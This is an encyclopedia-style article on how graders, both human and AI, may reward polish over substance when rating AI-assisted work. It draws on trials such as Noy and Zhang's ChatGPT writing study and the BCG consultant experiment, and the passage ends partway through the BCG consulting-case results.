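# Grader bias toward polished AI-assisted work in quality ratings

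## How quality is rated, and how polish can distort the rating

Grader bias toward polished AI-assisted work is a source of error in studies that measure how much AI helps people do their work. Many of these studies rely on quality ratings, in which a person or an AI model scores a text, plan or slide deck, or picks the better of two. Systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT produce fluent, long and neatly formatted text with almost no effort from the user. These surface features, along with correct grammar and a confident tone, make up the polish of a piece of work. Its substance is what it must get right to serve its purpose, such as correct facts, sound reasoning and feasible steps. A rating can rise because either one improved, and the score alone doesn't show which. Polish bias is the amount by which polish raises a rating beyond what the polish is worth for the task.

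Suppose a company asks two employees whether to stay in its warehouse for another five years. The current rent is $10,000 a month. A rival site costs $9,000 a month in the first year and $12,000 after that. One employee writes six blunt lines, with a typo, and correctly advises staying because the rival site would cost $84,000 more over the five years. The other writes three pages with headings, a summary box and a table, and advises moving to save $60,000, having wrongly applied the first-year rent to all five years. A manager who reads the rival site's terms will prefer the short memo, but a grader with forty memos to score probably won't read the terms and may well prefer the long one.

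Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, had more than 300 education and business students each grade one of two essays on economic globalisation. One essay was eloquent but did not properly answer the question. The other answered every part of it but contained 20 language errors planted by the researchers. The students graded first by general impression and then with a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. With the rubric, education students, most of them fairly new teachers, gave the eloquent essay 68 out of 100 and the complete one 58.5. Business students scored the two about equally with the rubric and put the complete essay five points ahead without it, so the preference for polish is not universal.

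Ratings depend heavily on who grades. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several versions. Some were short, some imitated a learner's faulty English, and some contained planted factual errors, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Based on ratings from paid crowd workers, a correct answer of about 100 words would beat an equally long one with several major errors only about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. A correct answer of 50 words would usually lose to the long wrong one. Based on ratings from 20 graders with master's degrees, the correct 100-word answer would beat the equally long wrong one about 83% of the time.

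### The usual trial

In most trials of AI assistance, researchers give a group of people the same task and randomly choose who may use AI. Graders then score the finished work without knowing who used AI, which is called blinding. They either rate each piece on a scale, such as 1 to 7, or make pairwise comparisons, picking the better of two pieces of work for the same task. The researchers compare the two groups' average scores or win rates and report the difference as a gain in quality. A well-known trial with consultants at Boston Consulting Group followed this design.

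In a smaller example, *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), university teaching assistants wrote feedback to students with or without an AI draft. Three course experts who had taken no part in the experiment then compared feedback from the two conditions. They saw the question, the rubric, the student's answer and the final score, but not which condition each piece of feedback came from. The researchers also shuffled the order within each pair, which guards against the kind of bias Wu and Aji found, where expert graders leaned toward the second answer and AI graders toward the first.

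Random assignment supports the conclusion that access to AI caused the difference in ratings, but a higher rating does not by itself show that the work is better, because graders may be rewarding polish. Blinding does not rule this out, since graders who do not know where a text came from can still see how polished it is.

### A model with three terms

A simple equation separates what goes into the reported gain:

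measured gain = a × (change in substance) + b × (change in polish) + c × (change in the grader's suspicion that AI was used)

Each change is the average for the AI group minus the average for the group without AI. The weight a is how many rating points graders add when substance improves by one unit. It depends on how closely they check the work and may be small for hurried graders. The weight b is how many points they add when polish improves by one unit. The weight c is how many points a rating changes when a grader goes from being certain that a human wrote the work to being certain that AI did. It is negative if graders mark down work they believe AI wrote and positive if they trust that work more.

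The figures below are invented. They describe a trial on a 7-point scale that reports a gain of one point.

| | Weight | Change with AI | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (0 to 10) | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.30 |
| Polish (0 to 10) | 0.3 | +3.0 | +0.90 |
| Suspicion (0 to 1) | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.20 |
| Measured gain | | | +1.00 |

These graders give more credit for a unit of substance than for a unit of polish. Polish still accounts for most of the gain in their ratings, because AI changed polish five times as much as substance.

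A negative c can also hide a real improvement. In a second invented trial with the same weights, the participants already write well, so AI doesn't change their polish. It improves substance by 1.6 units, which raises the rating by 0.8 points, but it also leaves telltale phrases that increase the graders' suspicion by 0.8 units, which lowers the rating by 0.8 points. The measured gain is zero, and the researchers would report that AI did not help.

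Researchers cannot work out the values of three terms from one average, so they need more information. They can check the substance against a known right answer, rewrite all the work in one style before grading, or ask graders to guess which pieces involved AI. The equation is a simplification because it treats the weights as constant, but polish may change how closely a grader looks at the substance.

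### When polish is part of the job

Rewarding polish is sometimes correct. A press release has to be clear and quotable for a journalist reading quickly, so good prose is part of what the client is paying for. A plan for shutting down a chemical plant has to list the right valves in the right order and be clear enough that nobody misreads it, but polish beyond that adds no safety. If graders give a credit of b for each unit of polish, and that unit is really worth b* in a given task, the polish bias in a measured gain is (b − b*) × (change in polish). b* is large for the press release and close to zero for the shutdown plan.

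A rubric is one way of fixing b* in advance. Rezaei and Lovorn's rubric gave 10 points out of 100 to writing mechanics and 25 to organisation and clarity, where polish also has a fair claim. In their breakdown by criterion, the eloquent essay led by 9.4 points overall. Mechanics and organisation account for 5.6 of those. But the two criteria for understanding the subject gave it another 4.5 points over the essay that had actually answered the question, when it should have been behind on both. (The breakdown counts more gradings of the eloquent essay than the paper's group sizes allow, so the exact split deserves some caution.)

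Some educators object to itemised grading and argue that graders should judge an essay as a whole. Rezaei and Lovorn reply that holistic grading suits a composition course better than a social science one, where answering the question matters more than the writing. Their reasoning also applies to most workplace documents, though the people who commission a rating seldom say how much the writing should count.

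### How polish raises a rating

The best-known mechanism is the halo effect, in which a general impression spreads to judgments of separate traits. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian psychology instructor, who was warm and enthusiastic in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Students also rated his mannerisms and accent less favorably in the cold version. To rule out a real difference on screen, the researchers played the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost identically in both.

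Most of the students Nisbett and Wilson questioned denied that liking the instructor had affected their ratings. Those who had seen the cold version believed instead that his accent and manner had made them dislike him. This suggests that asking graders to disregard polish may not work. Rezaei and Lovorn cite a 1966 study by Scannell and Marshall in which essays with language errors often scored lower even though graders were told to judge content alone. Rezaei and Lovorn's own graders gave the well-written essay 8.65 out of 15 points for its citations, although it had none.

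The classic example of a fluent talk with no real content is the Dr. Fox lecture of 1973, which Armstrong (1980) describes. A distinguished-looking actor with an invented biography lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education" to 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other educated listeners. The audiences found the talk clear and stimulating, and nobody noticed that it was nonsense, full of double talk, false logic and contradictions. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to new groups of students and got the same high ratings, but also asked whether the students had learned anything. The students said they had enjoyed the lecture but did not think they had learned from it, so the high ratings are better explained by a questionnaire that measured enjoyment than by listeners being deceived.

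A follow-up, whose abstract Discover Magazine reprinted, varied both delivery and content for 207 students. Ratings rose with the amount of content when the delivery was dull, but not when it was lively. In the model's terms, polish added points of its own and also pushed *a* toward zero. Students of the lively lectures also did better on a test, so some of the extra credit may have been deserved. But Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues later found, in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, that a fluent instructor made students more confident in what they had learned without teaching them more.

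A grader who cannot check everything may also treat polish as evidence of effort or skill, reasoning that someone who writes carefully probably thinks carefully. Several of Rezaei and Lovorn's graders defended a low mark for the correct essay by saying that its writer had not bothered to check the spelling. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that people rating AI answers make a similar inference, assuming that complex language comes from an intelligent author and that the content is therefore true. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers took density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

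Unlike the halo effect, this inference can be sound, as long as good workers find polish easier to produce than bad workers do. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) makes this point about job proposals that workers write in under two minutes on average. The proposals contain no information about ability in themselves, and they inform employers only because more able workers tend to send better ones. AI weakens the link between ability and proposal quality. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, concludes that reviewers of academic papers should mostly disregard the prose.

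In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used software to detect signs of AI in the abstracts of papers posted online before peer review. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers without such signs, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. The study is correlational, and it uses reviewers' verdicts as its measure of merit. Reviewers may have recognised that the papers were weak, or they may have recognised AI prose and marked it down.

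*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill and colleagues, gives a cleaner estimate from an experiment. Job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and evaluators judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. In the paper's formal model, AI makes pitches harder to tell apart if it helps novices about as much as experts, but easier if it helps experts far more. Evaluators did better with AI-assisted pitches from writers in non-English-speaking countries, which fits the second case and suggests that polish can still be a sign of skill.

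The remaining mechanism is recognition, which works through c. Graders who believe they have spotted AI text may react to its origin, and a mistaken belief can move a rating as much as a correct one. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with AI paraphrases of them. Most guessed which was which, though without much certainty, using cues such as uniform sentence length, a narrow vocabulary and bullet lists. Some of these cues are forms of polish, so polish and suspicion will tend to rise together in a real trial. The readers generally found the AI versions clearer but split on trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the human text and others the AI one. If suspicion causes such a split, c has opposite signs for different graders, and an average near zero could hide strong reactions.

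### Why agreement between graders is not enough

Researchers often report inter-rater agreement, the degree to which different graders give the same verdict on the same work. High agreement shows that a rating is reliable, meaning that another grader would probably give a similar score. It does not show that the rating is valid, meaning that the score reflects what it is supposed to measure. If ten hurried graders all prefer the warehouse memo with the wrong rent, they agree perfectly but have misjudged which memo is better.

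Adding more graders does not reduce a bias toward polish that they all share. Each score can be written as true quality, plus this shared bias, plus a personal error. Averaging over n graders only divides the variance of independent personal errors by n.

Wu and Aji measured agreement between graders with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Two AI models acting as graders, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1, had a kappa of 0.51 with each other, while no other pairing of crowd workers, experts and models got above 0.14. Yet both models rated fluent answers with several major factual errors above correct answers in ungrammatical English. The human experts judged only 200 pairs, but they rated the correct answers higher by a wide margin.

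A rubric does not guarantee agreement either. In Rezaei and Lovorn's experiment, scores varied more when graders used one, and the standard deviation among education students rose from about 10 points to 15. The graders had no training with the rubric, and training might have narrowed the spread. But Rezaei and Lovorn also cite the education writer Alfie Kohn's warning that graders agree most easily about things like spelling and organisation. Researchers who keep revising a rubric until their graders agree may end up with one that mostly measures polish.

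## Office writing tasks done with ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports a trial that became a model for much later work. Early that year, the two MIT economists recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and received guidance on using it. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an editor for technical documents, so that both groups had a similar interruption. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for good work.

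Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT. They gave each text an overall grade from 1 to 7 and separate grades for writing quality, content quality and originality. Noy and Zhang asked them to treat each text as if they had come across it at work, so each grader had to decide how much polish should count.

People with access to ChatGPT took about 40% less time on the second task, and their grades rose by 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a grade from the average). The article's chart shows a rise of 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.59. On the 7-point scale, second-task grades averaged 4.53 with access and 3.80 without. Grades for writing, content and originality rose by similar amounts. People who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points, while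 those who had done well kept their grades and saved time.

About 80% of the people offered ChatGPT used it, as did 10% to 20% of the comparison group, so the difference in grades between the two groups probably understates how much using ChatGPT raises a grade.

### What three graders can establish

Three graders read each text. The grades of any two who read the same text had an average correlation of 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this figure into the reliability of an average over k graders:

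reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 3 × 0.44 / (1 + 2 × 0.44) = 0.70

If the variance of a single grader's grades is 1, the correlation of 0.44 is the part that graders share, and the other 0.56 is personal taste and error. Averaging three graders leaves the shared part at 0.44 but cuts the personal part to a third, about 0.19, so the shared part makes up 0.44 of 0.63, or 70%. If three new graders from the same pool marked the same texts, their averages should correlate with the original ones at about 0.70. Reaching 0.90 would take twelve graders per text.

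A reliability of 0.70 is modest for judging one person's press release but good enough for comparing two groups of over 200 people, because individual errors mostly cancel out in a group average. However, any bias toward polish that the graders share also counts as signal in the formula. If half of the shared 0.44 reflected substance and half reflected polish unrelated to substance, the reliability would still be 0.70. But the three-grader average would correlate with substance at only 0.59, compared with 0.84 if the shared part were all substance.

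The graders' pay may have encouraged them to favor polished writing. They received $16 for a session of up to 14 texts, plus up to $8 depending on how closely their grades matched those of other graders. The bonus discourages careless grading, since random grades are unlikely to match. But it also gives graders a reason to predict what others will think, and fluent prose is easier to spot than a weak argument.

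### Better on every criterion, or a halo?

Grades for writing, content and originality rose by similar amounts. GPT-3.5 may have improved all three, for instance by supplying points that a hurried person would leave out. Or it may have improved only the prose, and the halo effect led graders to score content and originality higher too.

Grades from the first task suggest that the graders did not separate the criteria very well. In a March 2023 working paper, Noy and Zhang compared the writing and overall grades of texts that people in the ChatGPT group wrote before the experiment gave them access to it. For about half of these people, the average writing grade equalled the average overall grade. Good writers may also have good ideas, and an overall grade should take writing into account, but the separate grades carry less independent information than readers might expect from their labels.

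Another result from the working paper counts somewhat against a pure fluency effect. If ChatGPT mainly repaired prose, people who wrote poorly relative to their other skills should have gained the most. They did not, whether Noy and Zhang measured this by people's own ranking of their skills or by the gap between their overall and writing grades. However, the gap between two nearly identical grades is a noisy measure, and a person who ranks communication last among their skills may still write well.

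Participants added little to ChatGPT's text. In the published article, Noy and Zhang report that 33% of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited, while 53% said they had edited it. The editors were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. People who used ChatGPT got no better grades than its raw output, and longer editing was not associated with higher grades. The rise in ratings is therefore best understood as the difference between GPT-3.5's writing and a professional's. Most edits were minor, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence, so it's hard to tell whether the text needed no improvement or the graders would have missed one.

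The higher originality grades may also overstate how original the texts were. Many people handed in ChatGPT's answer to the same assignment almost unchanged, and a grader who sees at most 14 texts may not notice how much they resemble the others.

Noy and Zhang acknowledge that the tasks did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, and explain that exhaustively fact-checking open-ended research tasks would have exceeded their budget for evaluators. The trial therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT's texts would contain more errors in work where facts matter. Results from a survey two weeks later hint that gaps in ChatGPT's knowledge matter more in real jobs. People who used ChatGPT at work rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those who did not use it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge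 specific to their work, such as details of their customers or products.

The main estimate also does not adjust for text length, though it does adjust for occupation, task order, payment scheme and grader. If graders gave longer texts higher grades, the 0.45 includes that effect.

The trial gives good reason to believe that ChatGPT produced better prose in less time. Good prose is a large part of what makes a press release or a delicate email effective, so much of the credit graders gave for polish is probably deserved. The evidence for better content and more original ideas is much weaker, because graders may not have judged these separately from the prose.

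### A business problem with right answers

A task with known answers tests content better. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. An attached report contained the evidence in text, a figure and a table. Participants had to answer three questions about the problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already had the report.

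The researchers scored content and writing separately, each out of 10, with content counting for two thirds of the total. They gave up to 6 content points for the diagnosis and up to 4 for the solution. Replies whose solution missed the root cause received no points for the solution. The writing score covered spelling and grammar, clarity, organisation and tone. After sending the reply, all participants answered questions about the problem without AI.

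The table shows the effect of access to the assistant in standard deviations of the less-educated comparison group, except for the root cause, where it gives percentages. People with less than half of a post-secondary degree count as less educated.

| | Less educated | More educated |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | +1.20 | +0.82 |
| Content | +1.17 | +0.78 |
| Found the root cause | 49.5% → 84.1% | 64.7% → 88.1% |
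| Explained the root cause afterwards, without AI | +0.24 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Multiple-choice questions afterwards, without AI | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) |

Content scores rose almost exactly as much as writing scores. On its own, that could be another halo effect, because the grader, OpenAI's AI model GPT-5-mini, returned both scores for a reply together. The scoring rules also tie the two slightly, since a reply under 200 characters with no points for content automatically gets none for writing. Whether people found the root cause is much stronger evidence, because there is a right answer and fluent prose should not help a reply that names the wrong cause. The share who found it rose by 35 percentage points among the less educated and 23 among the more educated, so most of the content gain is probably real.

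This conclusion depends on how well the model graded. Cruces and colleagues gave it a detailed rubric with sample answers for each score, and told it to be extremely rigorous and to give no credit for anything a reply left out. They ran it ten times on every reply and averaged the scores. Any two runs had a correlation of at least 0.98, but this only shows that the model was consistent, because it could have made the same mistake in every run.

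The researchers also had two economics students grade 117 of the replies by hand with the same rubric. The students did not know who had used AI, and they were told not to become suspicious of answers that seemed too good. Their average scores correlated at 0.95 with the model's. This is a strong result for the total score, but the researchers do not report separate correlations for content and writing. The correlation would also barely change if the model gave every AI-assisted reply half a point too much. Comparing the AI group's lead under human and model grading would be a more direct check, and 117 replies should be enough to show a lead of around one standard deviation.

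Because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini come from the same company, the researchers repeated the grading with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 3.0. The measured benefit of AI was somewhat higher with Claude and somewhat lower with Gemini. An outside researcher who did not know who had used AI also had a model rank the replies against each other instead of awarding points, and the benefit remained. Bias in a single model is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

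The follow-up questions measure what people had understood. Less-educated participants with AI became somewhat better at explaining the root cause in their own words, but neither group improved on the multiple-choice questions, which covered the figure and a fact from the report. These gains are small compared with the gains in the replies, which makes sense given that 64% of the people who used the assistant submitted only its text. A correct answer that an employee pasted in is still useful to the boss, but the boss learns less about the employee from it.

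A reader could not have told two groups of participants apart by the quality of their replies, although the groups scored differently on follow-up questions. Both groups asked the assistant for help with most of the task, but one spent more time on it. The slower group's replies scored 1.88 standard deviations above the less-educated comparison group, and the faster group's scored 1.97. On the follow-up questions, the slower group scored 0.73 and the faster group only 0.07. Participants chose how long to spend, so more capable or more interested people may have taken longer.

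### Essays with AI, and a week later without it

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested whether better-rated writing goes with greater knowledge. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use AI. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and about a week later took another test and wrote a new essay, again without AI.

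Most essays had three or four graders, who held master's degrees or doctorates, scored from 0 to 10, and did not know which students had been allowed AI. As in the ChatGPT trial, graders had a financial reason to agree, because a grader whose scores resembled the others' had a better chance of winning a $10 bonus. Contractor and Reyes averaged the human scores with those of an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1. They asked the model about each criterion in a separate request so that its score on one could not influence its score on another, but the human graders had no such safeguard.

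The table gives the effect of being allowed AI in the first session, in standard deviations of the comparison group.

| | First session, with AI | A week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall essay quality | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| Organisation | +0.31 | +0.15 |
| Writing style and clarity | +0.29 | +0.27 |
| Accuracy | +0.29 | +0.22 |
| Evidence and examples | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Relevance to the question | +0.12 | +0.20 |
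| Knowledge test | +0.28 | +0.21 |

In the first session, accuracy rose as much as style, while evidence and relevance rose less. A week later, evidence had the largest gain. These rankings are uncertain because each estimate for the essays has a margin of error of about ±0.3.

The test scores make it more plausible that the higher marks for accuracy were partly deserved. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher right after studying and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later difference falls just short of statistical significance. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, since more students in the AI group admitted to using forbidden help on that test. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15. On the later test, no students reported breaking the rules and the proctors saw no violations.

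The later essays are useful because AI could not have polished them. The students who had been allowed AI still got better ratings, but their overall lead of 0.24 also falls short of conventional significance. AI had no significant effect on length in either session, so length does not seem to explain the ratings.

Students used AI in very different ways, which these averages do not show. A research assistant read the students' chat logs and sorted the users into those who had AI help them understand the topic, those who had it do the work, and those who did both. Contractor and Reyes then compared each group with the students who were not allowed AI.

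| | Students | Text flagged as AI-written | Essay with AI | Test the same day | Essay a week later | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI to understand | 46 | 21% | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Did both | 20 | 57% | +0.89 | +0.58 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Had AI do the work | 7 | 86% | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

In the first session, essay ratings rose with the share of AI-written text, not with what the students knew. Students who used AI to understand the topic did better on the test than the comparison group, but graders rated their essays barely higher. The seven students who had AI do the work got by far the highest ratings, but their lead was gone a week later. Weighting each group's rating gain by the number of students in it suggests that the 27 students who let AI do some or all of the work accounted for well over 80% of the average gain in the first essays.

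The AI-written essays may well have been better in content as well as style, so this does not show the graders were wrong to prefer them. The groups are also very small, and students chose how to use AI. But the pattern suggests that the higher ratings in the first session came mostly from AI-written text, even though the average student in the AI group had also learned more.

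## Consultants at Boston Consulting Group using GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), published in *Organization Science*, reports an experiment on AI at work that 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) took part in during May and June 2023. About half of them developed a new product, a task with no right answer. The others worked on a business case that had a right answer, and graders also rated how well they argued for the answer they gave.

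For each task, the researchers randomly divided the consultants into three groups. One had no AI, one had OpenAI's GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because taking part in earnest counted towards their annual bonus and BCG told supervisors which consultants had done best. Almost everyone offered GPT-4 used it.

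### Eighteen questions about a shoe

In the product task, 385 consultants had 90 minutes to plan a new shoe for a neglected market or sport. They answered up to 18 questions, which included listing at least ten ideas, dividing the footwear market into segments, naming competitors and writing copy for a press release.

Ten MBA students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI, and three of them read each answer. The researchers treated every question as a test of creativity, analytical thinking, writing or persuasiveness, and wrote a rubric for each skill. They told the graders to focus on quality rather than length, although the older research on essays with language errors suggests that such instructions may not work.

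Some of the rubrics explicitly include polish. The writing rubric gives marks for clarity, organisation, grammar and spelling. Top marks for analysis require a comprehensive answer, which favours long ones. Much of this is reasonable for press copy, and the researchers told consultants to use headings and subheadings in the last question. But they set no right answers for questions such as the list of competitors, so graders had to judge accuracy for themselves.

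Consultants without AI scored 4.38 on average. Those with GPT-4 scored 1.31 points higher, and those who also had the overview scored 1.48 points higher. A randomly chosen consultant from the overview group would have a higher average score than a randomly chosen one from the group without AI about 98% of the time. Consultants with GPT-4 also answered 91% to 93% of the questions, compared with 82% for those without it. This is an additional benefit, because the averages leave out unanswered questions.

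News of the experiment spread through a working paper of the same title by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), which reported that quality improved by more than 40%. At that stage two graders had scored each answer, and the gains were 1.75 points with the overview and 1.56 without it, relative to an average of 4.10. With three graders, the gains fell from 42.5% and 38% to 33.9% and 29.9%. If the researchers kept the first two grades and added a third, the gains in the new grades must have been only about 0.95 and 0.81 points. The consultants' answers were the same, so the choice of graders alone changed the main result by eight or nine percentage points.

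### Points and percentages

The researchers also had GPT-4 grade the answers. They later hired product and industrial design students with experience in footwear, who graded the consultants' ideas one at a time for creativity. Three of these students then graded the answers to all 18 questions. Percentages in the table are relative to the average without AI.

| Graders | Average without AI | Gain with GPT-4 | Gain with GPT-4 and overview |
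|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, all answers | 4.38 | 1.31 (29.9%) | 1.48 (33.9%) |
| GPT-4, all answers | 7.10 | 1.22 (17.1%) | 1.35 (19.0%) |
| Design students, all answers | 4.50 | 1.61 (35.9%) | 1.75 (38.9%) |
| Design students, single ideas | 4.04 | 0.47 (11.7%) | 0.57 (14.0%) |

The MBA students' grades and GPT-4's grades showed similar improvements in points, but these came to 33.9% for the students and 19.0% for GPT-4. The percentages differ mainly because GPT-4 gave everyone higher marks, even though its instructions were to act as a harsh writing professor who was not afraid to give low scores. Dividing the MBA students' gain of 1.48 points by GPT-4's average of 7.10, instead of their own average of 4.38, gives 20.9%. The different baselines therefore account for about 13 of the 15 percentage points between the two results.

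Percentages are a poor way to describe gains on such a scale, because its starting point is arbitrary. If the graders had made the same judgments on a scale from 0 to 9, every score would be one point lower and every gain would stay the same in points. But the MBA students' 33.9% would become 43.9%, and GPT-4's 19.0% would become 22.1%.

Measuring improvement in points also has a weakness, because the scale ends at 10. In GPT-4's marks, answers could rise by only 2.9 points from an average of 7.10, and the overview group gained 47% of that. In the MBA students' marks, the same group gained only 26% of the possible rise from 4.38. It is therefore hard to say which set of marks shows the bigger improvement. GPT-4's marks are also weak as independent support, since it had helped to write many of the answers.

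The working paper's comparison of stronger and weaker consultants has a similar problem. Among consultants who used GPT-4, those who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved on their earlier scores by 43%, and those in the top half by 17%. The same gain in points is a larger percentage for people who start lower. Some people also score in the bottom half because of bad luck or a harsh grader, and they tend to do better the next time with or without AI. Weaker consultants may well have gained more, but these two figures exaggerate the difference. The journal article omits the figures but still concludes that weaker consultants gained more.

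### Whole answers and single ideas

The gains in the table are lowest when design students graded single ideas. The researchers split the consultants' lists for the first question into about 3,850 separate ideas and shuffled them. Four design students rated each idea for creativity from 1 to 10. The researchers told them to ignore grammar and spelling, and did not tell them that AI had helped with some ideas.

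The gains were about half a point when the design students graded ideas one at a time. When three of the same students graded whole answers to all 18 questions, they found gains more than three times as large. One possible reason is that splitting the lists removes much of the polish. A grader who sees one idea can't be impressed by the list's length, its layout or a confident introduction. An excellent first idea also can't raise the scores of the nine that follow. Some polish remains, since an idea may still have a catchy name and a well-written description.

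Polish may not explain the entire difference, because the two exercises differed in other ways. The single ideas came from one question, and the design students judged only their creativity. The other 17 questions included press copy and memos, where GPT-4 may have helped more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the graders of single ideas were not considering whether a shoe would make business sense.

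Splitting a list into separate ideas also keeps graders from rewarding its variety, which is part of its substance. Ten ideas for ten different markets are worth more than ten versions of the same running shoe, but a grader can see that only by reading the whole list.

Repetition across consultants may have had the opposite effect. In the working paper, the researchers used software to measure how similar the ideas were in meaning. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 were more alike than ideas from consultants without it, and ideas from 100 sessions with GPT-4 alone were the most alike. Design students who read thousands of ideas in random order probably noticed the repetition and gave lower marks for creativity. If so, part of the lower gain reflects a real shortcoming of the AI-assisted ideas, which would matter to a company that collects ideas from many employees but not to one that asks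 a single consultant.

A better test would have the same people grade the first question's lists both whole and as single ideas, then compare the gain from GPT-4 under each method. The researchers have most of the grades for this, because three of the design students marked that question both ways, but they report the whole-answer gains only for all 18 questions together. For now, the grades for single ideas are good evidence that GPT-4 improved the content somewhat, because a gain of about half a point remained after removing the effects of the lists, their layout and (as far as graders followed instructions) their spelling.

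### Spelling, length and copied text

The researchers checked whether better spelling and grammar could explain the higher grades. They ran the MBA students' graded answers through LanguageTool, a program that flags likely errors. It found no errors in about half of the answers written without AI and in about 73% of those written with AI. The researchers adjusted the gains for errors, once using the number of errors in an answer and once using errors per 100 words.

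| | Gain with GPT-4 | Gain with GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| Adjusted for number of errors | 1.44 | 1.59 |
| Adjusted for errors per 100 words | 1.29 | 1.44 |

The unadjusted gains differ slightly from those above because this analysis treats each answer separately instead of averaging by consultant. Adjusting for the error rate reduces the gain by only about 5%, so the researchers are right that correct spelling and grammar explain little of it. However, these are a small part of polish, which also includes length, headings, layout and tone.

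Adjusting for the number of errors makes the gain larger, because answers with more errors got higher grades, by 0.115 points per error. The likely explanation is that long answers contain more errors and graders gave long answers higher marks, despite being told to disregard length. Answers with more errors per 100 words, however, got lower grades.

None of the published analyses adjusts for answer length. The researchers must have counted the words in each answer to calculate the error rate, so they could easily have made this adjustment. It would not be conclusive, because a longer answer may include more good points. But if the gain in ratings fell sharply among answers of similar length, there would be reason to doubt how much of it reflects better thinking.

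As in Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT trial, many participants handed in text that was mostly the model's. In the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared each answer with the most similar reply the consultant had received from GPT-4, on a scale from 0 (nothing matched) to 1 (identical). Consultants' averages clustered around 0.87, which usually means that someone changed a few words. The overview led to more copying, so the higher grades in the group that received it may come partly from handing in more of GPT-4's text.

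Consultants who copied more from GPT-4 got higher scores. The fitted line runs from 7.55 for no copying to about 8.8 for copying everything. The working paper does not specify who gave these scores, but they appear to be GPT-4's, since the human graders gave consultants with AI less than 6 on average. Copying may have produced better answers, or GPT-4 may have given higher marks to text that resembled its own.

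So much copying may also have weakened the blinding. A student who marked hundreds of answers to the same question must have seen many that were nearly alike, and may have guessed why. The researchers do not report asking graders which answers they thought involved AI. If graders marked down the answers they suspected, the true gain would be larger than measured.

### A clothing company with one right answer

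The other 373 consultants wrote a note to the head of Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. They had up to an hour to recommend one brand to invest in for revenue growth and suggest ways to improve it. They received a financial spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews led to a different conclusion.

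BCG consultants marked each recommendation as right or wrong, and GPT-4's grades matched theirs in more than 97% of cases. Separately, business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part in the experiment rated the notes from 1 to 10 for how clear, coherent and persuasive they were. The researchers did not tell these raters which brand was the right choice.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
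|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence, all notes | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Coherence, right answers only | 5.95 | about 6.7 | about 7.4 |
| Coherence, wrong answers only | 5.33 | about 7.1 | about 6.8 |

(The approximate figures add the researchers' estimated gain, which adjusts for differences between the consultants, to the average without AI.)

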